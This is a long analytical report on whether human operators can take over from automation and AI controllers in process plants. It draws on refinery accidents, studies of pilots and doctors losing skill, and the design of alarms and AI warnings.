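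Unlike a crew over the ocean, a plant operator can often call a supervisor or send someone to look at the equipment. More people do not guarantee a better takeover, though. China Airlines 006 carried five flight crew, but two were resting when the trouble began, and the g-forces then kept them from helping. On Air France 447, the captain returned to alarms and two confused colleagues, without having seen how the problem began. A supervisor who arrives in a control room halfway through an upset has the same difficulty.

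Pilots must also hold a licence and pass regular simulator checks, while most chemical plant operators have no comparable national licence. These checks are valuable, but they test only the situations their designers thought to include. The captain of China Airlines 006 had passed two proficiency checks in the previous 13 months and had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training. Both Air France copilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it included none of the messages that confused them on the night of the accident.

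Regulators have long asked designers to keep people informed. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, calls for automation to show its mode and intent, announce a failure or degradation, and allow manual override. An autopilot like the one on China Airlines 006 could meet the last two requirements and still surprise its crew, because it had not failed and the captain could disconnect it at any time. To prevent such a surprise, the standard would have to require a warning that the automation was nearing the limit of the correction it could make.

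In 2022 the FAA advised airlines to make managing the flight path the crew's first priority, whether or not the autopilot is on, and to have pilots practice manual flying. US airline rules still require at least two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests, but research for EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Honeywell, by contrast, expects its plant agents to widen each operator's responsibilities. Aviation's caution does not prove that this would be unsafe in a slower process, but the plant should have to show that one person can still take over everything the agents were running.

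## What do plant accidents show about operators stepping in?

Operators who step in during an upset often have to work from wrong information. In three refinery accidents, at Milford Haven in 1994, Texas City in 2005 and Toledo in 2022, liquid built up where it should not have been. Faulty instruments, poor displays, too few staff and decisions to keep the plant running contributed more to these accidents than long hours of passive watching did. All three refineries had conventional automation, and at Texas City operators were running the critical part by hand, so the accidents offer only an analogy to AI control.

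### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady its cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. For several hours, liquid flowed into one of the distillation towers but none flowed out at the bottom.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a shut control valve blocked the tower's outlet while the control system showed the valve as open. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), which is mainly about Texas City, adds that the readings for the tower's level and outflow at Milford Haven were also wrong. An operator who doubted one of these three indications could not have resolved the doubt by checking the other two.

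The displays made the problem harder to find because they showed the unit in separate, detailed sections, with no overview. The control system also did not calculate a **material balance**, which compares what enters a piece of equipment with what leaves it, and the operators did not know how to calculate one themselves.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, 275 alarms went off, or one every 2.4 seconds. Busy professionals in the simulator study described earlier needed 26 seconds per alarm. At that rate, one person would take about two hours to deal with all 275.

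Pressure in the tower eventually rose too high and forced liquid into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke at the outlet of the drum that is supposed to catch liquid before it reaches the flare. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people but killing no one.

These operators had far longer than EEMUA's recommended minimum for responding to a safety alarm, but the extra time did not help because their instruments were misleading. The Health and Safety Executive also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. That criticism is fair, since operators can stop the feed without diagnosing the fault. Operators who cannot make sense of the readings have a good reason to stop, but may find it hard while each new alarm seems to indicate something they can fix.

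### Texas City, 2005

The raffinate splitter at BP's Texas City refinery was a 52-metre-tall distillation tower that separated raffinate, a mixture of hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy product. Operators restarted it on 23 March 2005 after a maintenance shutdown.

The accident began with a poor handoff between operators. A night operator filled the bottom of the tower from a satellite control room and then stopped, which the startup procedure did not provide for. He recorded none of the completed steps and left about an hour before his shift ended. The day operator learned what had happened from a colleague who had not done the filling and from a one-line log entry. He took the entry to mean that only the tower had been filled, but the piping and heat exchangers were also full.

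He also believed he had been told not to send the heavy product to storage, so he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. The outside operators, who work on the equipment itself, thought the instruction was about the light product. Managers had decided at a morning meeting not to start the tower at all, but nobody told the crew.

The level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of the tower. It calculated the level from the buoyant force on a displacer, a weight hanging in the liquid. Once liquid covered the displacer completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density instead of its depth. As the furnace heated the liquid, it became less dense, so the displayed level fell while the tower filled.

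| Time | Displayed level | True level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 99% | 4 m | The night crew stops filling the tower |
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m | Operators light two more furnace burners |
| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m | Operators increase the fuel |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m | Operators cut the fuel and begin to open the outlet valve |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m | More liquid is leaving than entering |
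| 13:14 | – | Full | Liquid overflows at the top and the relief valves open |
| 13:20 | – | – | The vapour explodes |

The operator believed the false reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A second high-level alarm, independent of the transmitter, should have gone off during the night but never did, and he took its silence as confirmation. The alarm connected to the transmitter had been on since 3:09 a.m., but crews routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it, so he had no reason to see it as unusual. A sight glass on the tower could have shown the level directly, but it had been too dirty to read for several years.

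One clue remained. At 10:10, the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. Even on those figures, the tower was gaining

(20,000 − 4,100) ÷ 24 ≈ 660 barrels an hour

The true gain was larger, because the outflow reading was also false and probably nothing was leaving. But the two flows appeared on different screens, the system did not calculate the balance, and BP had not trained its operators to calculate it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) noted that British investigators had recommended overviews and material balances after Milford Haven.

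When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it had in earlier startups. They vented some gas and reduced the heat. The experienced supervisor, who had left for a family emergency, phoned shortly after one o'clock and suggested opening another vent. In each case they responded to the pressure without finding out why it was rising.

The day operator became worried that no heavy product was leaving, and he opened the outlet valve in steps. This was the right correction, but it came too late and made matters worse at first. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents of the tower then heated quickly, expanded and boiled over into the pipe at the top.

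Three relief valves opened and sent about 52,000 gallons of liquid towards an old vent drum whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby temporary trailers and injured 180 people. The crew had about six minutes between the first valve opening and the explosion. They cut the furnace fuel but never stopped the feed. Hundreds of alarms registered at 13:20:04, after the explosion.

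The operator at Texas City had too few warnings, while the operators at Milford Haven had more than they could use.

### The dispute over blame at Texas City

In its final report, BP emphasised that its staff had not followed established procedures. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company called this one of the critical factors in the accident. The procedure required the operator to keep the outlet valve in automatic, with a target level of 50%.

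The CSB accepted that he departed from the procedure, but asked why. In 15 of the 19 startups it examined from the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the transmitter's range. Crews ran the level high because, if it fell too low, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid and shut down, which would end the startup and could damage the furnace tubes. The low-level alarm had gone off nine times in those startups. Managers had access to the computer records of all this but did not act on them, and they certified the procedure as up to date every year.

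The CSB has the better explanation. The operator did break the rule, but different crews broke it in most of the startups on record, and blaming one operator doesn't explain why. A company that replaced the operator and changed nothing else could expect the next one to do much the same.

The procedure still matters because automatic control would probably have kept the tower from overfilling. The displayed level never fell below 78% that day, so a control loop with a target of 50% would have kept opening the outlet valve, even with the faulty transmitter. The measurement misled a person because it was wrong about the direction of change, but simple automation would have coped because the measurement was still on the correct side of the target. That was luck, since a transmitter that failed at 40% would have led the same loop to close the valve.

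### Toledo, 2022

BP had another overfilling accident nine months after Texas City. During a startup at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, a newly installed level transmitter failed and operators overfilled a distillation tower whose outlet was closed. Liquid reached the fuel gas system and flames shot out of two furnaces.

Something similar happened on a larger scale at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. An upset that began elsewhere in the refinery caused a tower to overfill with naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol. The naphtha got into a drum that normally holds fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces and boilers. Two operators went to drain the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour caught fire and killed them both.

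The control room received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. That averages about 51 every ten minutes, five times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. The CSB concluded that the flood distracted the console operators and contributed to delays and errors. It also criticised the company for not shutting down the affected equipment or otherwise making it safe as the upset spread.

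The men who died at Toledo knew there was liquid in the drum and were trying to remove it. Studies of console operators leave out this kind of danger, because taking over a plant can also mean sending people to open valves by hand. A supervisor in the control room may need to decide whether anyone should be standing next to the process, as well as what the process requires. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) cited the Toledo investigation in a digest on Texas City, published twenty years after that explosion.

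### How much of this was an out-of-the-loop problem?

None of the three accidents clearly shows an operator having to take over after hours of quiet monitoring. At Milford Haven and Toledo, staff had been dealing with an upset for hours. The day operator at Texas City had been adjusting the tower himself all morning. He had six years' experience at the console and had taken part in four startups in the previous five years.

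Fatigue may also have weakened the operator's attention at Texas City. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and usually slept five to six hours a night. The CSB estimated that he was 43.5 hours short of sleep and concluded that fatigue had probably contributed. Tired people tend to fix on one explanation, but a rested person might also have accepted the operator's, because the level reading and the silent alarm both supported it. Fatigue better explains why nobody compared the two flows in three hours. The CSB found no sign that phone calls or a safety meeting in the control room had distracted him.

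The operators clearly did not understand the process well enough, but automation was not the cause. BP's training did not cover the danger of overfilling a tower, and its list of safe operating limits gave no maximum level for this tower. Crews had learned from experience that a low level caused trouble and a high level did not. This complicates Bainbridge's argument that operators learn a process by acting on it. These operators did learn that way, but they drew the wrong lesson from 19 startups without an explosion.

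Most of the remaining causes at Texas City lay outside the operator's control:

- **Instruments and maintenance.** Staff had reported the faulty level transmitter before the startup, but supervisors decided that there was no time to repair it. When technicians began testing the alarms, a supervisor told them that the unit was already starting up.
- **Staffing.** One person ran three process units from the console. BP had estimated that this took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all three were steady, and the startup came on top. An internal review in 2001 had called for a second console operator during startups.
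- **Training budget.** Between 1998 and 2004, the company cut its training department from 28 people to eight. The unit had no simulator.
- **Equipment.** No automatic device would stop the feed if the tower overfilled, and the vent stack had no flare to burn what came out.

Milford Haven had a similar mixture, including poor maintenance and changes to the plant that nobody had assessed for their consequences.

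Accounts of operator error usually give too little weight to the missing automatic device. On the column described earlier, a safety system would trip the process if the operator failed. At Texas City, the operator was the last barrier against overfilling, and he had no working measurement of the level.

An AI controller would have received the same false reading. It might have done better if it also calculated the material balance, which software can do continuously. Alhazmi's experiment did not test this, because it included no sensor faults. Designers of AI controllers could reproduce this fault now by letting the level reading fall while the tower fills, then check whether the controller detects it.

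### How often does operator response matter?

The most quoted figures come from the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the research group that grew out of Honeywell's visits to five plants. Bullemer and Reising report that the study team examined those plants' incident reports and found that, on average, 42% of the sources of abnormal situations were people and their working conditions, 36% were equipment and 22% were the process itself.

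These percentages depend on what plant staff chose to write down. The team used reports from 1992 and 1993, left out slips, trips and falls, and found a general reluctance to name people as the cause. It therefore thought 42% was probably too low. The share attributed to people also varied between plants, from 35% to 58%.

The category "people and working conditions" covers much more than operators responding badly. Within it, missing or inadequate procedures made up 27% of the causes, failure to follow a procedure 24% and wrong or inadequate actions another 24%. Failure to recognise a problem made up only 5%, or about 2% of all sources. But reports are most likely to miss this kind of failure, because an investigator can see from the records that somebody closed a valve, but only the operator knows what they thought was happening.

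Between 2008 and 2012, the consortium analysed major accidents in more detail. Its studies covered 42 accidents, 29 of them in the United States. The analysts identified the failures in each investigation report, meaning anything that, if corrected, could have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its harm. They then used a standard classification to trace the causes of each failure.

| Type of cause | Number found in 42 accidents |
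|---|---|
| Management system | 279 |
| Equipment-related | 166 |
| Direction of work | 159 |
| Communications | 131 |
| Procedures | 82 |
| Training | 64 |
| Human engineering, such as displays | 56 |
| Quality control | 27 |

Bullemer and Reising count everything except the equipment causes as human performance, which comes to 82%. They note that this agrees with the 80–85% reported by a 1990 chemical industry study. Their broad definition makes the agreement less impressive, since nearly any cause counts as human if management systems are included. Even some of the "equipment" causes were poor design reviews, which are also the work of people.

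The 82% is also a share of causes, and one accident can have dozens, so it does not mean that operators caused 82% of accidents or that a better response from them would have prevented that many. Neither study reports how often an operator had a fair chance to stop an incident and failed to take it, which is the figure a plant designer would want.

Lack of communication was the most common single root cause, found 76 times, and inadequate displays appeared 40 times. Both problems were also present at Texas City. But the analysts worked from written reports without interviewing anyone, and they favoured severe accidents that were reported in enough detail to analyse, so their findings may not apply to ordinary upsets.

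Records of particular failures are somewhat easier to interpret. The distillation specialist Henry Kister reviewed 900 cases of tower malfunctions. The CSB reports that more of them began at the base of the tower than in any other section, and half of those at the base involved a high liquid level. In a British analysis of 718 leaks and spills, overflow was the second most common cause. So the accidents at Milford Haven and Texas City were severe examples of a common fault, and plants had good reason to prepare operators for it.

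### The upsets that leave no report

Accident files leave out most of the occasions when an operator stepped in and succeeded. Suppose a plant has one abnormal situation a day, roughly the rate the consortium's study team found, and a serious accident every ten years. Operators would then get through about 3,650 abnormal situations for each serious accident. Studying only the accident would give a very poor idea of how well operators take over.

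Texas City had several of these near misses. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled after an undiagnosed blockage at its bottom pumps. Operators struggled for 24 hours to lower the level, but the reading stayed at 91%. Relief valves opened, and a large amount of flammable vapour escaped from the vent stack. The crew shut down the unit and sprayed the area with water until the release stopped. In August 2004, liquid escaped from the vent stack of a different unit after a level alarm failed. A gas detector raised the alarm, and staff again sprayed water and shut down the process.

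Operators deserve credit for both shutdowns, but luck also helped. In 1994 they had kept the tower running for a day with a fault they did not understand, much as the crew did for three hours in 2005. If there had been an ignition source near the vapour cloud, the same response could have ended in disaster. Anyone compiling a record of successful takeovers would therefore need to separate the operators' decisions from luck, which is as difficult as it is after an accident.

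Lieberman more clearly succeeded when he found the false pressure reading during his daily round, and the case is on record only because he later wrote about it.

Companies often fail to learn even from near misses they know about. The CSB found eight serious incidents involving the isomerisation unit's vent drum between 1994 and 2004, two of them with fires, but the refinery had investigated only three of the eight. It also had not investigated two startups since 2003 in which pressure had probably opened the splitter's relief valves.

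Upsets under AI control could go unrecorded in the same way. An operator who distrusts the controller, switches it off and steadies the column by hand may leave only a line in the shift log. The lack of a reported accident at Yokkaichi or Fadhili is therefore weak evidence about how hard the takeovers are. Simulations, by contrast, record every run, including the needless interventions that did no harm in Alhazmi's experiment. A plant could keep a similar record by logging every time an operator overrides or stops the AI, what the operator thought was wrong, and what the process did next.

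## Do people lose the skill to run a process by hand?

People lose some of the skill, and some parts of it fade faster than others. After years of automation, experienced pilots can still fly an aircraft by hand, though less precisely, but many make serious mistakes when they have to navigate or deal with a faulty instrument without the computer's help. There is much less evidence from process control, and most of it comes from students and trainees on simulators. Nobody appears to have tracked how well working operators run a unit by hand after years of advanced control or AI.

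### What an operator can forget

An operator who has to take over a distillation column after an AI has run it for two years may have kept one skill and lost another. **Hand control** is moving the steam valve by about the right amount and waiting for the column to respond. **Diagnosis** is working out from the pressure and the valve positions that the condenser has fouled. **Knowledge of procedure** is remembering the steps of a restart in order.

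In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe a 1971 study in which researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. They had retained their handling of the controls surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

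Pilots who use an autopilot still do some flying, however. Airlines let them switch the automation off now and then, and expect them to check its work the rest of the time. Casner and colleagues asked whether this was enough to preserve their skills.

### Pilots without their automation

Researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot and by hand, and navigated both with the flight computer and with older radio equipment. The researchers also switched off the system that announces failures, then made three instruments fail.

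| Skill | Task without automation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Hold the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Hand control | Hold the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Navigation | Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Navigation | Find the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Diagnosis | Altimeter lags behind the true altitude | 12 of 16 pilots left their altitude |
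| Diagnosis | All airspeed readings are wrong | 15 of 16 pilots set off the stall warning |

With the autopilot on, the pilots missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes. They did somewhat worse by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 16 pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss. Only one pilot completed the navigation task without a significant error. Most could still operate the old radio equipment, but they made errors because they did not consistently check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

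The pilots almost always noticed that an instrument was behaving oddly. But five did not check the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, as they had on Air France 447, half the pilots set off the stall warning between four and 13 times. Those who sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others.

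Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow along mentally while the automation works. That is plausible, but inattentive pilots might navigate badly even without years of using automation.

The study also has no record of how well these pilots navigated before they used automation, so its conclusion that they lost skill is an inference from their early training. The comparison between skills is also slightly unfair, because 11 of the 16 sometimes flew with the autopilot off, though usually with steering guidance on the display, while none still practised with the old navigation equipment. Navigation may have declined more partly because the pilots practised it less, not only because thinking skills fade faster.

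A larger study found a clearer loss of manual flying skill. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

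The two results are compatible because a pilot can become less precise without making an error large enough to matter. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as missing a speed by more than 10 knots or an altitude by more than 300 feet, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the approach path. The long-haul pilots may also have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned pilots to fleets at random.

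An operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have kept their manual skills. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. According to a Flight Safety Foundation summary, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

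The studies of pilots suggest that an experienced chemical plant operator who takes over from the AI will probably still know how to adjust a valve. The greater danger is that the operator will stabilize the wrong variable or trust a bad reading, because their ability to work out what is happening in the plant has faded.

### Students on a simulated column

The closest test of skill loss in process control used a simulated debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane and lighter substances. James Henry of Lamar University trained engineering students for about three weeks to run it, then left advanced control on for different periods. After one week, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to 30%, and it stayed at that level after longer periods.

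These figures come from Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), an interview with Dave Strobhar. He founded the Center for Operator Performance, the group of plant operating companies and vendors that commissioned the work. He did not say how many students took part or what counted as accurate. Emerson (2021), which supplied the simulator, had announced the project as a study of how too little or too much work affects operators, with results due in 2022.

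Strobhar expects working operators to score higher than students but to show the same pattern. The pattern could also differ, because the students had practised for three weeks, while an operator may have run a column for ten years, and the studies of pilots suggest that thoroughly learned hand control lasts. The students may have lost the skill quickly more because it was new than because of advanced control. The experiment would need a group that spent the same weeks without using the simulator at all to distinguish these causes.

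Conventional advanced control has also left operators some practice, because it is often off. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites older surveys in which it ran an average of 77% of the time on ethylene plants, and 86% in a survey reported by Shell. That would leave it off roughly 50 to 85 days a year. The regulatory loops usually keep running then, so operators practise coordinating the column more than moving its valves. A more reliable AI controller would, by Bainbridge's argument, take away even this practice.

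### Refreshing a procedure

Barbara Frank and Annette Kluge of Ruhr University Bochum have studied how people can retain a skill they seldom use. Their participants learn to run a simulated water-treatment plant, then have a refresher before a later test. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) compared three refreshers in three experiments with 80 people each. Participants practised the task again, took a test on it or went through the steps in their heads (symbolic rehearsal).

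Two related experiments, with 68 people each, tested how well people retained the skill of starting up a simulated plant. Practising the startup and having to demonstrate it both helped, although demonstrating it took more mental effort. Symbolic rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge helped people remember what to do. These cheaper methods may therefore be enough for remembering the steps, but remembering them doesn't ensure that someone can carry them out on a process that responds slowly.

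Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a review by the group, reports that even minor refreshers have an effect. But these experiments ran over weeks, and a continuous plant may go years between startups. They also focused on tasks people had already learned, while an abnormal situation may require a response that nobody has taught the operators.

The few studies done with people from industry are small. *What should I do now?* tested 24 trainee chemical technicians in a virtual-reality emergency and found that they made fewer errors and responded faster after refresher training. Because the trainees had little experience to lose, the result is better evidence of the training's effect than of how veterans' skills fade. According to the study, the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

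### A warning from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on AI and skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on only some days.

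One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the earlier period, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the later period, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

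This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of the examinations under study. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if those earlier rates had been partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

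One of the study's figures makes its explanation less certain. With AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before AI arrived, though not by a statistically significant amount. In 20 randomised trials, AI had raised detection by 8 percentage points on average. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI could not make up for it, but a change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

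Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused and less motivated without AI. If so, the doctors needed to regain the habit of searching carefully, and a refresher on what adenomas look like would not have helped much.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, object to treating any such change as harm. Doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination, which they call skill reallocation. They consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. In their reply, Budzyń,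 Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 examinations, half with AI. Doctors with high detection rates improved even without AI, and the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that the team included developers of the AI system. This study was also observational, so the question is still open.

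The doctors in both studies kept working without AI part of the time. An operator whose controller runs for years without a break gets no such practice, so even the reassuring result may not apply to a plant.

### How to keep the skill

Some plants switch off advanced control for a week at a time so that operators can practise. Strobhar calls this very expensive training and suggests that an hour in a shift might work better, but he has no data on how much practice is enough.

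The two schedules can cost about the same, because one hour in every 12-hour shift and one week in every 12 are both 8.3% of the year. If advanced control earns a plant $1 million a year, either schedule costs about $83,000 a year. The hourly schedule is better if skill fades within two weeks, as the students' did. But a column can take tens of minutes to respond to a change, so an operator on the hourly schedule might hand back control just as the result appears. The hourly schedule also requires far more switches, each of which can disturb the process.

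Manual practice on a live plant is safest when the process is steady, the operator has time and the automation is ready to resume. Takeovers are also easiest under these conditions. Operators can't foul a condenser or falsify a level reading on a live plant for training, so they have to practise faults on a simulator.

Familiar drills are not enough to prepare operators for unexpected faults. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) found that pilots handled emergencies better when they came as rehearsed than when they came unexpectedly. An operator who knows that Tuesday's exercise is a cooling-water failure practises the response without having to recognise the fault. Instructors can change the fault and its timing, include instruments that give false readings, and sometimes run a session with no fault. Pilots who trained on unpredictable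 and varied scenarios have coped better with new surprises in a simulator.

Plants can also train operators directly in diagnosis. Joseph Borders and Gary Klein tested a method called ShadowBox with operators on an ethylene plant simulator. At key points the trainees ranked possible actions or the information they wanted, then compared their rankings with the experts'. Chemical Processing's *Military Training Technique Improves Operator Performance* (2015) reports that the trainees finished scenarios faster and were 26% better at identifying root causes. The Center for Operator Performance paid for this study too, and the article does not say whether the benefit lasted.

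The most sensible approach for a chemical plant is probably to combine short spells of manual operation, while the unit is steady, with unannounced faults on a simulator. Nobody has shown how often either is needed. A plant can also decide that nobody will run the unit by hand. Strobhar says some batch plants, which make products one lot at a time, have accepted this because their automatic sequences have become too complex. This is reasonable if the process can stop safely, but the plant should then not rely on an operator to take over when the automation fails.

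### Operators who never ran the unit by hand

Refresher training is meant for operators who have already learned to run the process by hand. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on manual flying apply only to pilots who mastered it at the start, and that a change in early training could invalidate them. A plant that hires operators after installing its AI controller is changing early training in this way.

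These operators may also be slow to discover which skills they lack. Strobhar points out that advanced control performs like an experienced operator no matter who is at the console, so it partly makes up for the retirement of veterans. It also hides the difference between a veteran and a beginner until it switches off. He quotes an operator who said that it "makes good operators better and bad operators worse".

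Operators are unlikely to gain the skill they lack by watching a good controller. In Okumura and colleagues' study, doctors with low detection rates did not improve at working without AI over three years, although AI had regularly shown them what to look for. *Build Operator Expertise Faster*, in Chemical Processing, argues that facts learned without real or simulated experience may add little to an operator's performance. Yet Strobhar's *The Missing Step in Operator Training?*, in the same magazine, says that many training programmes explain and demonstrate a task but leave out practice.

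New operators need to run the unit themselves before they supervise the AI, for long enough to make mistakes and see the results. At Yokkaichi, the simulator used to train the controller could in principle be used to train people too. They would learn to set the two valves without risking the product, but only for upsets the simulator can reproduce.

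## Do better alarms, displays and AI advice help operators step in?

Better alarms, displays and AI advice help people act sooner, but there is weaker evidence that they help more people succeed. In experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant, AI advice made people much faster at handling two fairly simple faults but made little difference during an alarm flood. Colouring the alarms by priority seemed to help more during the flood. Most participants were students, and none had to cope with advice that stayed wrong.

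### What deserves an alarm

The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm much as IChemE does. A message that a pump has started isn't an alarm if nobody has to act on it. Plants have set up many such messages as alarms anyway, because adding one in software costs almost nothing.

To remove them, plants use a process called **rationalisation**. A team of operators and engineers goes through the alarms one by one and writes down the likely cause of each, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. If there is nothing for the operator to do, they delete the alarm. Otherwise they give it a priority based on the time available and the severity of the consequences. A common target is 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

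Suppose a team reviews the 85 °C alarm on the fouled reactor. The alarm gives the operator 16.7 minutes before the trip, and the operator needs about 15. The temperature rises 0.6 °C a minute, so moving the alarm to 83 °C would add 3.3 minutes. But if the reactor sometimes reaches 83 °C without a fault, operators will learn to ignore the alarm.

Some alarms matter only in certain plant states. A low-flow alarm, for example, is a nuisance while the pump is down for repair. With **state-based suppression**, software detects the plant's state and hides the alarms that don't apply, or changes their limits. It can also hide the many alarms that predictably follow a single event, such as a compressor trip. Operators can **shelve** an alarm themselves, which hides it for a set time.

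Alarm suppression depends on the review team's judgement of what is normal. At Texas City, crews routinely filled the tower past its high-level alarm during startup. A careless team could have classed that alarm as a nuisance and suppressed it, instead of asking for the tower's maximum safe level, which BP's operating limits did not include.

### How many alarms are too many?

EEMUA's alarm guide, EEMUA 191, and the two standards recommend limits for each operator.

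| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | 1 in 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
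| | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| Daily average (ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) | About 150 | Very likely acceptable |
| | About 300 | The most an operator can manage |

The guide and the standards largely agree, since 150 alarms a day is about one every ten minutes. But a plant could average 150 a day and still have alarm floods, with 100 alarms in half an hour and 50 over the rest of the day. The standards therefore also recommend that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. A plant could meet this target and still spend almost 88 hours a year in alarm floods, probably when its operators most need clear alarms.

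Even ten alarms in ten minutes is a lot for an operator who also has to find a fault. The busy professionals in the simulator study described earlier took 19 seconds per alarm, and at that pace ten alarms take more than three minutes. Alarm counts also don't measure difficulty, since ten alarms from one failed pump are easier to handle than ten from unrelated faults. Lowering the alarm rate is worthwhile, but it may not improve the outcome. In a simulator study of ethylene-plant operators, better alarms reduced workload but did not reduce flaring.

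### Warnings before the alarm

Predicting alarms also gives operators more time. In the experiment by Adhitya and colleagues, students with about 28 seconds' warning diagnosed faults sooner but no more accurately. This is probably because a prediction that the pressure will soon be too high does not explain why it is rising. The warning lets operators who already know the likely causes start work earlier, but others may reach the wrong diagnosis sooner.

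Honeywell claims that its Experion Operations Assistant, an AI tool for control rooms, gives much longer warnings, of 5 to 12 minutes. If that lead time is measured from the alarm, five more minutes would give the operator of the fouled reactor enough time to step in. The operator would have 21.7 minutes before the trip and would need 18, including time to work out what a learned controller had done. But if the reaction sped up as it got hotter, the operator would have only 13.5 minutes, which is not enough.

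A 12-minute warning would be harder to produce. The alarm sounds 8.3 minutes after the feed increase, so the tool would have to warn operators almost four minutes before the increase, while the temperature was still exactly 80 °C. It could do so only by detecting that the cooling valve had no travel left, which a simple alert on the valve position could also do.

A lead time also describes only the events that the tool predicted. A plant needs to know how many events it missed and how often it warned of nothing. Suppose a unit has one upset a day, and a tool checks for trouble in each of the day's 144 ten-minute periods. It catches 90% of upsets and gives a false warning in 2% of the quiet periods:

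- True warnings: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 a day
- False warnings: 143 × 0.02 = 2.9 a day

Only about one warning in four would signal a real upset, so operators might reasonably start to ignore the warnings, even though the tool caught nine upsets out of ten.

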